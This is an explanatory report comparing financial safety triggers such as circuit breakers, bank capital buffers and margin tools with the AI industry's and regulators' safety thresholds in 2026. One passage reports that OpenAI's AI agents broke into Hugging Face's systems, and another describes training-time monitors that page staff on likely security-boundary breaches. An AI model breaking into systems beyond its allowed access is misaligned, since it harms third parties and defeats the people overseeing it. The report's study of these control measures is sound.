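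*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the trading halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit a separate upper limit on their price during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the circuit breaker. That result comes from a small group of shares. The Chinese market was already falling in January 2016, and two days of trading cannot show how far it would have dropped without the circuit breaker.

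The American circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes when the index falls 7% and again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. The 7% level halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. A group of exchange representatives and trading firms reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell further after each halt, with daily lows between 8% and 12.2%, short of the 13% level. On 11 March it fell 6.1%, then rose without reaching the 7% level.

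These figures are only indirect evidence, since a low reached after a halt doesn't show whether investors rushed to sell before it. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market's opening, which left little time for a rush to develop. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' international trade body, tests for the effect more directly, using detailed trading records. It finds that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

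The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But a halt happens only after prices have fallen a long way, so steep falls before halts are unsurprising. To tell whether the rule made the falls steeper, researchers need to know how prices would have moved without it, which the Center acknowledged was hard to establish. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose just after trading resumed, but concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

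### What separates the cases

The condition for leaving early, p × L > c, helps explain why some thresholds seem to set off a rush and others don't. For a rush to start, people must be able to judge how close the threshold is, stand to lose a lot if it is reached before they leave, and lose little by leaving early.

| Case | How visible was the distance to the line? | Cost of being caught | Cost of acting early | Rush towards the line? |
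|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions in prime funds, 2020 | Published daily and closely watched | A fee of up to 2%, or up to ten business days without access | Very low | Strong evidence |
| Households in prime funds, 2020 | Published daily, but apparently little watched | The same | Very low | No sign of one |
| Chinese shares after the 5% pause, 2016 | Visible throughout trading | No selling until the next trading day | Selling after a steep fall | Likely, on limited evidence |
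| American shares before the 7% halt, 2020 | Visible throughout trading | A 15-minute wait | Selling after a steep fall | Mixed, mostly against |

The consequences of being caught in a trading halt may better explain the difference between China and the United States. In March 2020, an American investor who failed to sell before the 7% halt could try again 15 minutes later. Visibility can't explain the difference, since investors in both countries could follow the index.

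An earlier American halt was more like the Chinese ones. On 27 October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for 30 minutes. When the market reopened, investors knew that the next halt was close and could end trading for the day. Prices fell to the second level within 24 minutes. The MWCB Working Group reports a consensus that the levels were too low, and a belief that the threat of closure and the small gap between the levels may have added to the selling. It draws no conclusion about the current 20% level, which would also close the market for the day, because the index has never come close enough to test it.

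Money market investors lost almost nothing by acting early. Li and colleagues report that the lowest share price of any institutional prime fund during the run was $0.998, so even an investor who left at the worst moment got back nearly the whole dollar. Investors who sell stocks in a crash, by contrast, lock in a large loss and miss any rebound.

Cipriani and La Spada found that investors withdrew more when leaving was even slightly easier. Many fund companies also offered government funds, which hold safer debt, and investors could switch to one more easily within the same company. Where government funds made up 10 percentage points more of a company's range, its prime funds lost an extra 0.3% of their assets a day, or about 6% over the run. The effect was the same for households, who had shown no sign of watching the 30% line, so an easy exit made the run worse whether or not investors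 were reacting to the threshold.

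## What did finance change, and did it help?

After the 2008 crisis, regulators could not stop banks and traders from reacting to danger, so they mostly tried to make the reaction smaller. A bank or trader that sets more aside in calm times has to raise less money and sell fewer assets when measured risk jumps. Regulators applied this idea to bank capital, margin and the models banks use to measure their own risks. Reforms that removed a trigger entirely, as the SEC did when it ended the 30% link, were rarer.

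### Capital to build up in good times

Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, set as a percentage of their "risk-weighted assets". This is the total of a bank's loans after each is multiplied by a weight, which is higher for riskier loans. In 2010, as part of Basel III, the Basel Committee, which writes the international bank rules, introduced an extra requirement called the countercyclical buffer, usually between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Each country's authorities raise it when lending grows dangerously fast and release it when trouble comes.

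Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100. It must hold capital of 7 to meet its permanent requirements and another 2.5 for the countercyclical buffer, and it holds exactly 9.5. A loss of 1.5 leaves it with 8. To get back to 9.5% without raising capital, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to 8 / 0.095, or about 84. If the authorities cancel the buffer, the same capital supports assets of 8 / 0.07, or about 114, and the bank can keep lending.

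The authorities need some way to tell when lending has grown too fast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) offers the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares a country's debt with its own history:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − long-term trend of that ratio.

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whoever lends it, so banks cannot lower the figure by steering customers to other lenders. A reference rule then converts the gap into a buffer:

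- If the gap is 2 points or less, the buffer is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- If the gap is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 points, for example, gives a buffer of 1.25%. In tests on past banking crises, the gap gave better warning than bank profits, loan losses or asset prices. Property and share prices had usually fallen back towards their trend well before a crisis, so authorities who followed them would have released the buffer too early.

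The credit-to-GDP gap can also give the wrong signal, because it widens when GDP falls. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 2 percentage points and the buffer is zero. If a recession then cuts GDP by 5% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to about 158%. The trend moves slowly, so the gap grows to almost 10 points and the formula gives a buffer of nearly 2.5%. An authority that followed the formula mechanically would raise banks' capital requirements during the recession, making the countercyclical rule procyclical.

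The Basel Committee warned of this problem and left the final decision to the authorities' judgement. They must publish the gap regularly and explain their decisions, but they may set a different buffer from the one the formula gives. The European Central Bank (ECB) calls this approach guided discretion. Publishing the gap makes it harder for officials to hide inaction.

The timing rules also differ for increases and cuts. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead so that banks can raise the capital gradually, while a cut takes effect at once. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), which restates the guidance, keeps this arrangement and recommends that authorities say how long they expect a release to last. A bank that expects the requirement to return within months may be unwilling to use the freed capital for lending.

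### The releases of 2020

When the pandemic began, eight of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a countercyclical buffer above zero or had announced one. Seven of them fully or partly cut it in the first quarter of 2020. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) notes that neither these cuts nor two earlier ones followed a credit boom, the situation the Committee had designed the buffer for.

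The evaluation compared changes in capital requirements with changes in lending at up to 162 banks between 2015 and mid-2021. Cuts in the countercyclical buffer were weakly linked to faster lending during the pandemic, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between banks. Cuts in other capital requirements were more clearly linked to faster lending. The evaluation estimated that cutting these requirements by one percentage point was associated with lending growth about one to three percentage points higher over half a year.

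The buffer may have performed poorly simply because it was small. Few countries had one, and most of those had set it low, so there was little to release. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting borrowers' incomes, so it is hard to attribute any change in lending to the capital rules alone.

### Buffers that banks would not use

Banks also have buffers that authorities do not release, including a permanent one of 2.5%. A bank may let its capital fall into these buffers in a crisis, and in 2020 supervisors encouraged banks to do so. Many seem to have cut lending instead. Berróspide and colleagues (2021), cited by the Basel Committee, studied 16 American banking groups. Groups whose capital exceeded their requirements by less than the median amount reduced lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to the others, and were more likely to end relationships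 with borrowers. Couaillier and colleagues (2022) found that the quarter of euro-area banks closest to their thresholds cut credit to companies by about 3.5 points relative to other banks. But Duncan and colleagues (2022) found no significant relationship between spare capital and lending in a broad set of American banks.

Banks are cautious partly because falling into the buffers restricts the dividends and bonuses they may pay. Of 13 jurisdictions that the Basel Committee surveyed, eight tighten the restriction gradually as capital falls, while the other five ban payouts as soon as a bank enters the buffers. Such a cliff, where obligations jump instead of rising gradually, gives banks the same reason to stay well above the threshold that the 30% line gave fund managers. Banks also fear that investors will see falling into the buffers as a sign of weakness.

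Another obstacle is the leverage ratio, a separate rule that requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they are. The same capital can count towards both rules, so a bank that uses its buffer may breach the leverage ratio. Among 144 banks in mid-2021, about a tenth could not have used any of their buffers without breaching the ratio, and on average banks could have used 73%. In *How usable are capital buffers*, Leitner, Dvorak and colleagues also found that overlapping requirements partly blocked the use of buffers in the euro area between 2016 and 2022.

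The economist Charles Goodhart told a story about this kind of reserve. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and is glad to see one taxi left, but the driver cannot take him because a local rule requires a taxi to be waiting at the station at all times.

### A buffer for normal times

Many authorities concluded that they needed more capital they could explicitly release, and that they should require it without waiting for a credit boom. They now aim for a "positive neutral" rate, which keeps the countercyclical buffer above zero when risks are neither low nor high. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted or were adopting this approach, with target rates from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland.

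The change makes timing less important. An authority with a 2% buffer already in place can respond to a pandemic or a war, neither of which shows up in credit data beforehand. It also starts from a higher base if a boom develops. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit, so the formula's maximum would have been too small even if an authority had read the credit-to-GDP gap perfectly.

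The ESRB, the European Union's board for monitoring risks to the financial system, reports that 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a positive buffer in force or announced by the end of March 2026. Buffers that authorities cannot release still make up most of the total in the euro area. In December 2025 the ECB proposed merging all the layers into two, one releasable and one not. According to Zawya's *ECB proposes simpler bank capital rules*, the releasable layer would combine the countercyclical buffer with a separate buffer for systemic risks. The plan needs the European Commission's approval.

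Capital usually costs banks more than borrowed money, so higher requirements in calm times raise their costs, which they may pass on to customers. Britain and the Netherlands partly offset the new buffer by lowering other requirements, while Australia and Sweden did not. The ECB (2025) saw no sign that capital requirements were holding back credit in the euro area, but it is not neutral, because it favours such buffers. The Bank of England kept its buffer rate at 2% on 26 November 2026, according to the Chinese news service Yicai (2026). TMTPost, another Chinese outlet, reported that on the same day the Bank confirmed other changes that allow banks to lend more than £100 billion, and warned that further capital cuts would leave banks less able to absorb shocks.

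### Three ways to steady margin

The same trade of calm-time cost for crisis-time relief is easier to see in margin. European rules have required clearing houses since 2013 to use at least one of three tools against sudden increases in initial margin:

- **An add-on.** The clearing house collects at least 25% more than its model gives, and lets traders draw down the extra when margin is rising sharply.
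- **Weight on stressed periods.** It gives at least 25% of the weight in its calculation to data from past crises, so that a run of calm days cannot push margin too low.
- **A floor.** It never charges less than it would if it estimated volatility from the past ten years.

Suppose a clearing house that looks only at recent volatility would require $4 million of margin on a trader's position in calm markets and $10 million in a crisis. Suppose also that data from past crises alone would give $10 million, and the ten-year estimate would give $6 million.

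| Tool | Margin in calm times ($ million) | Margin in the crisis | Extra cash to find in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Add-on of 25% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% weight on stressed periods | 5.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Ten-year floor | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

None of the tools lowers the amount the trader must have posted by the height of the crisis. They make the trader post part of it earlier, so every million the trader does not have to find during the crisis is tied up throughout the calm years instead. In this example, the tools raise margin in normal times by between a quarter and a half. Their ranking depends on the chosen figures, and a different ten-year history could make the floor the weakest tool.

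Each tool can also fail in its own way. The add-on helps only if the clearing house releases it in time and does not rebuild it while markets are still in trouble. The floor has no effect once margin has risen above it, and it falls if the last crisis drops out of the ten-year window. Weighting past stress works less well in a crisis worse than any before it. If margin based on recent volatility alone would be $14 million, the weighted average would be only $13 million. The trader would post less, but the clearing house would have less protection than it appears to need under current conditions.

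European clearing houses already had these tools in March 2020, and their initial margin still rose. Meeting the minimum standard therefore did not prevent large calls, though margin might have risen further without the tools.

In January 2025 the Basel Committee and two other international bodies, CPMI (for payment systems and clearing houses) and IOSCO (for securities regulators), published ten proposals on initial margin in cleared markets. Most of them concern information. Clearing houses would give traders simulators that show how much margin they would owe in rougher markets, and would publish comparable measures of how strongly their margin responds to volatility. They would also set clear rules for when staff may override a model. The proposals do not set a common floor or cap the size of margin calls, and they do not bind clearing houses until regulators write them into rules. The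 European Union already required some of this by law, and in 2024 it extended a duty to provide margin simulations to the firms that clear trades for clients.

A margin simulator helps traders who use its forecasts to set aside cash or arrange credit. Traders with no spare cash may instead sell before the margin call arrives, just as investors in prime funds withdrew their money before a gate could stop them. More warning therefore reduces the pressure to sell only if traders also hold more liquid assets.

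### Limits on banks' own models

A large bank may use its own risk models to set its capital requirement, as the German banks did in 2008. The final Basel III rules of 2017 limit how far those models can reduce the requirement. Under the rules' output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets must equal at least 72.5% of the figure that the regulators' standard method gives.

If the standard method gives 100, and the bank's own models give 55 in a boom and 70 in a recession, the floor requires the bank to use 72.5 both times. Without the floor, its requirement would rise by 27% just as its losses mounted. The floor has no effect on a bank whose models give 80 in a boom and 100 in a recession, because both figures are above it. Regulators wanted the floor mainly to stop banks from understating their risks, so any steadying effect is a useful by-product. The European Union is phasing it in, from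 50% in 2025 to the full 72.5% in 2030.

Evidence on the models themselves supports some limit. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) applied six common methods of forecasting risk to the shares of large American financial companies from 1970 to 2012. Each day's highest Value-at-Risk forecast was, on average, 2.26 times the lowest. For the median company, this ratio peaked at 7.62. The models largely agreed in calm periods and disagreed most in crises, when banks and regulators have the greatest need for them.

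Regulators also changed the measure for trading risk from the 1-in-100 loss to "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and tied the calculation to the worst period on record. A requirement based on the worst past period cannot fall just because markets have been quiet. But Danielsson and colleagues tested the version proposed in 2013 and found that disagreement between models roughly tripled, mostly because of a choice about how to use overlapping periods of data.

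Abandoning risk-sensitive rules would stop requirements from rising in a crisis, but it would also reward hidden risk-taking. Suppose a bank must hold capital of 3 for every 100 it lends, whoever the borrower is. If it can charge 4% on safe mortgages and 9% on loans to struggling companies, it has a strong reason to switch from the mortgages to the company loans, and its capital ratio will look the same afterwards. A clearing house with fixed margin has a similar problem, because a trader who defaults in a volatile market can leave losses far larger than the collateral.

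This is why reformers kept the risk-sensitive rules and added minimum requirements beneath them. One of these, the leverage ratio, is a fixed minimum that stops banks from hiding risk. But it does not fall when authorities release a buffer, so it can prevent banks from using the capital that the release was meant to free. Floors also push banks towards the same official weights, which could make their responses more alike.

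### Can the cure be procyclical?

Macroprudential policy ("macropru"), which is aimed at the financial system as a whole, can itself make booms and busts worse. In *Why macropru can end up being procyclical*, Danielsson, Macrae and colleagues (2016) support fixed rules and good crisis management, but doubt that officials can successfully tighten and loosen policy as the cycle turns.

Timing is their most serious concern. Officials act on indicators that lag behind events, and their decisions take time to work, so a restriction meant for a boom may take effect during a bust. In 2007, the Japanese authorities told banks to limit loans to property developers just as foreign lenders were leaving the same market, and a severe credit crunch followed. Market measures of risk are especially poor guides. In the three years before the 2008 crisis, the volatility of American shares averaged only about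 10% a year.

The credit-to-GDP gap partly escapes this criticism because it follows debt instead of market prices. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the indicator, accepts many criticisms of it but finds that it has been a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to how much capital banks would need to cover loan losses, which is a different task from predicting a crisis.

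Danielsson and colleagues also expect banks that foresee tighter rules in a few quarters to lend as much as they can beforehand, which would speed up the boom and lower the quality of the loans. The 12 months' notice for a higher buffer gives banks time to do this. The logic is the same as in a run on a fund, but Danielsson and colleagues offer no data showing that banks have behaved this way. The incentive should also be weaker than in a fund run, because the buffer applies to all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, including loans made before it took effect.

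A policy that smooths the cycle may persuade people that the world is safer and encourage them to take more risk. Officials may also fail to loosen the rules when they should. After 2008, they raised capital standards and restricted credit during the slump, which Danielsson and colleagues consider procyclical. The releases of 2020 are evidence that officials will loosen when needed, at least in a shock that nobody could blame on the banks. Loosening the rules for banks that had caused a crisis would be much harder to defend in public.

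Tightening in a boom is harder still. In *The fatal flaw in macropru*, Danielsson and Macrae (2016) compare it with setting interest rates, where a central bank has a clear inflation target and decades of research to draw on. Macroprudential officials have no agreed target, and their decisions create obvious losers, who lobby against them. According to a biography of former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan that the paper cites, the Fed knew about the danger from subprime mortgages before 2008 but could do little because Congress wanted more people to own homes.

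Before the pandemic, 19 of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had neither set nor announced a buffer, which is consistent with this worry. But the reason may be more innocent, since authorities that had not used the buffer told the Committee that credit growth did not justify it or that they preferred other tools. A positive neutral rate reduces the political problem because officials can build the buffer before a boom begins. It does not help them raise the buffer above the neutral rate once a boom is under way.

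### Which reforms have evidence behind them?

The best-supported claim is that easing capital requirements in a downturn helps sustain lending. German banks cut credit in 2008 where higher measured risk raised their requirements, and banks lent more in 2020 where authorities lowered requirements. Evidence for the countercyclical buffer itself is weaker. In a model of Canadian banks cited by the Basel Committee, Ríos-Rull and colleagues (2020) found that releasing a buffer does little for total lending because it affects only banks with little spare capital, though a buffer well above 2.5% had a larger effect.

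There is some evidence that the buffer also restrains lending during credit booms. Switzerland applied a version to mortgages alone, and Behncke (2022) found that the banks it constrained slowed their mortgage lending and lent less relative to the value of each home. The case for the positive neutral rate rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Most of the new rates took effect after 2022, so the 2020 releases did not test them.

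There is strong evidence that the old 30% link harmed money market funds, but not yet that its replacement will work better in a run. Arithmetic shows that the margin tools must reduce the jump in margin from a calm market, but not whether smaller calls would have prevented many forced sales. The case that the output floor protects against procyclicality is weaker still. It depends on whether the capital requirements from banks' models fall below the floor in good times, and no recession has yet tested the floor at full strength.

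## Which safety triggers do AI companies and regulators share?

Bank regulators could fix their shared triggers because they knew exactly which ones fired and when. AI safety rules are less clear. As of December 2026, the strictest are promises that each company writes and interprets for itself, while the rules that bind many companies mostly require only a notification.

### Anthropic's policy and its 2026 rewrite

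Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its framework in September 2023. In May 2025, the company still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

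A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to the industry measures alone. The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy describes four thresholds:

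- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds.
- AI that organisations rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage.
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, for now meaning AI research.

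Crossing one of these thresholds no longer requires a halt by itself. Anthropic commits to delay only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. The policy requires no delay if a less careful rival is close behind or the evidence about rivals is unclear.

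Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

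Applying these thresholds takes a lot of judgement, as the automated-research threshold shows. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly in part because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

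Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

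On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The determination did not trigger an automatic halt, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic can also pause when no threshold requires it. On 30 November it suspended the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its latest measures "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

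### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 version called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, noted that the company had not yet done so.

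OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model then in development. The company paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the others continue.

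Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra finding and a recent incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so it is unclear how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

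The same announcement described a much faster trigger. Software monitors OpenAI's most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore expected to pause when in doubt, whereas Anthropic's policy allows the company to continue when it is in doubt about competitors.

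Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning" tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one, then plans a response and reviews the case for safety before release. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that all three frameworks link rising capability to stronger security and tighter controls on deployment.

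The frameworks share a design, but the companies have not agreed on common threshold levels. Each company chooses its own tests and decides which results cross a threshold. A model's hacking ability might cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing any of Anthropic's four, none of which is specifically about cyberattacks.

Some clauses tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, while OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews reported.

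### Compute lines and reporting deadlines

Laws rely more on things that outsiders can count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of that number is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

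A developer can therefore tell when planning a training run whether it will cross the threshold. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Otherwise it must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to fine developers under these rules began on 2 August 2026.

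The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. They run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

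Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

The Code also commits its signatories not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. This commitment could stop a release, but each developer defines its own risk levels, so the signatories have no common threshold for stopping.

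California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

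California's SB 53 in principle gives legal force to triggers that companies wrote for themselves, but the two largest independent labs keep their legal and voluntary documents separate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A company can therefore change its more ambitious promises without necessarily changing the text that regulators enforce.

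New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill in December 2025 removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes an OpenAI proposal to write these state laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal law. A federal version would give every American developer the same reporting trigger. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* mentions a Justice Department task force on litigation over AI laws, so the state rules may not last in their present form.

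### A secret threshold and a voluntary accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licensing. PBS reported that the review period was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

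Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it.

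Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified criteria with the EU's published ones. A classified threshold is harder to rush towards than a published one, such as the 30% threshold for money market funds. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that officials could widen or narrow the review without public notice. Developers might then learn only late in a project that the review applies to them.

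Nolan cites reports that, while the government reviews a model, the framework keeps it in a high-security environment and limits access by the developer's own staff. If several companies submitted models in the same month, this could slow work at all of them, though each would have chosen to take part.

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies must fix the problems these layers find, but the accord sets no danger threshold or deadline, so it contains no trigger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating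 ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could eventually produce a shared trigger.

### What cloud providers can cut off

A cloud provider could stop a developer more abruptly than any of these regulators could, by switching off the computers that train and run its models. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if it decides that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. In January 2021, Amazon took the social network Parler offline over posts that encouraged violence, about a day after warning it. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, mostly in private, and may have stronger protection.

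Cloud providers must refuse customers under American sanctions, but neither SB 53 nor the June order requires them to cut off a developer whose model crosses a safety threshold. Two earlier proposals went further. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large AI training runs. A year later, Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's AI work promptly, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

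The leading labs depend on few computing suppliers. Nolan notes that Anthropic has computing deals with Amazon, Google and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI has rented computers from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, among others. A decision by Amazon could therefore affect both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each has other suppliers but would probably struggle to move a large training run at a day's notice. Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own, and Google also supplies computers to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

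Even a cloud provider has little power over a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can monitor, update or withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded.

### The triggers side by side

| Trigger | What is measured | When it fires | Who must respond | How fast | How automatic | How it ends |
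|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds | Model abilities, use and pace of AI progress | Four levels described in words | Anthropic | Reports every 3–6 months; 30 days for a riskier internal model | Executives decide | No fixed end |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Two levels per risk, described in words | OpenAI | Before release; during development if Critical | Company decides | When OpenAI judges safeguards sufficient |
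| OpenAI's security alert | Model behaviour | Likely breach of a critical boundary | Staff on call | 30 minutes | Automatic alarm, human pause | False alarm ruled out, or staff resume work |
| Google DeepMind's capability levels | Dangerous abilities | Early-warning result, then company assessment | Google DeepMind | Before release | Company decides | When the company accepts the safety case |
| EU compute line | Training operations | Above 10^25 | Developer | Notice within 2 weeks | Automatic presumption | Successful challenge |
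| EU Code incident rule | Harm involving a model | Serious incident | Signatories | 2–15 days | Deadline fixed; people classify the incident | Final report |
| California's compute line | Training operations and revenue | Above 10^26; more duties above $500 million | Developer | Continuing duties | Automatic | Revenue duties end if revenue falls below the line |
| California's incident rule | Harm or loss of control | Critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Deadline fixed; people classify the incident | Once reported |
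| New York's incident rule, from 2027 | Harm or loss of control | Safety incident | Large developers | 72 hours | Deadline fixed; people classify the incident | Once reported |
| June 2026 order | Advanced cyber ability | Classified level | Developers that volunteer | Access for up to 30 days | NSA director decides | Review period ends |
| September 2026 accord | Nothing specified | No level | Six signatories | No deadline | Companies decide | No end date |
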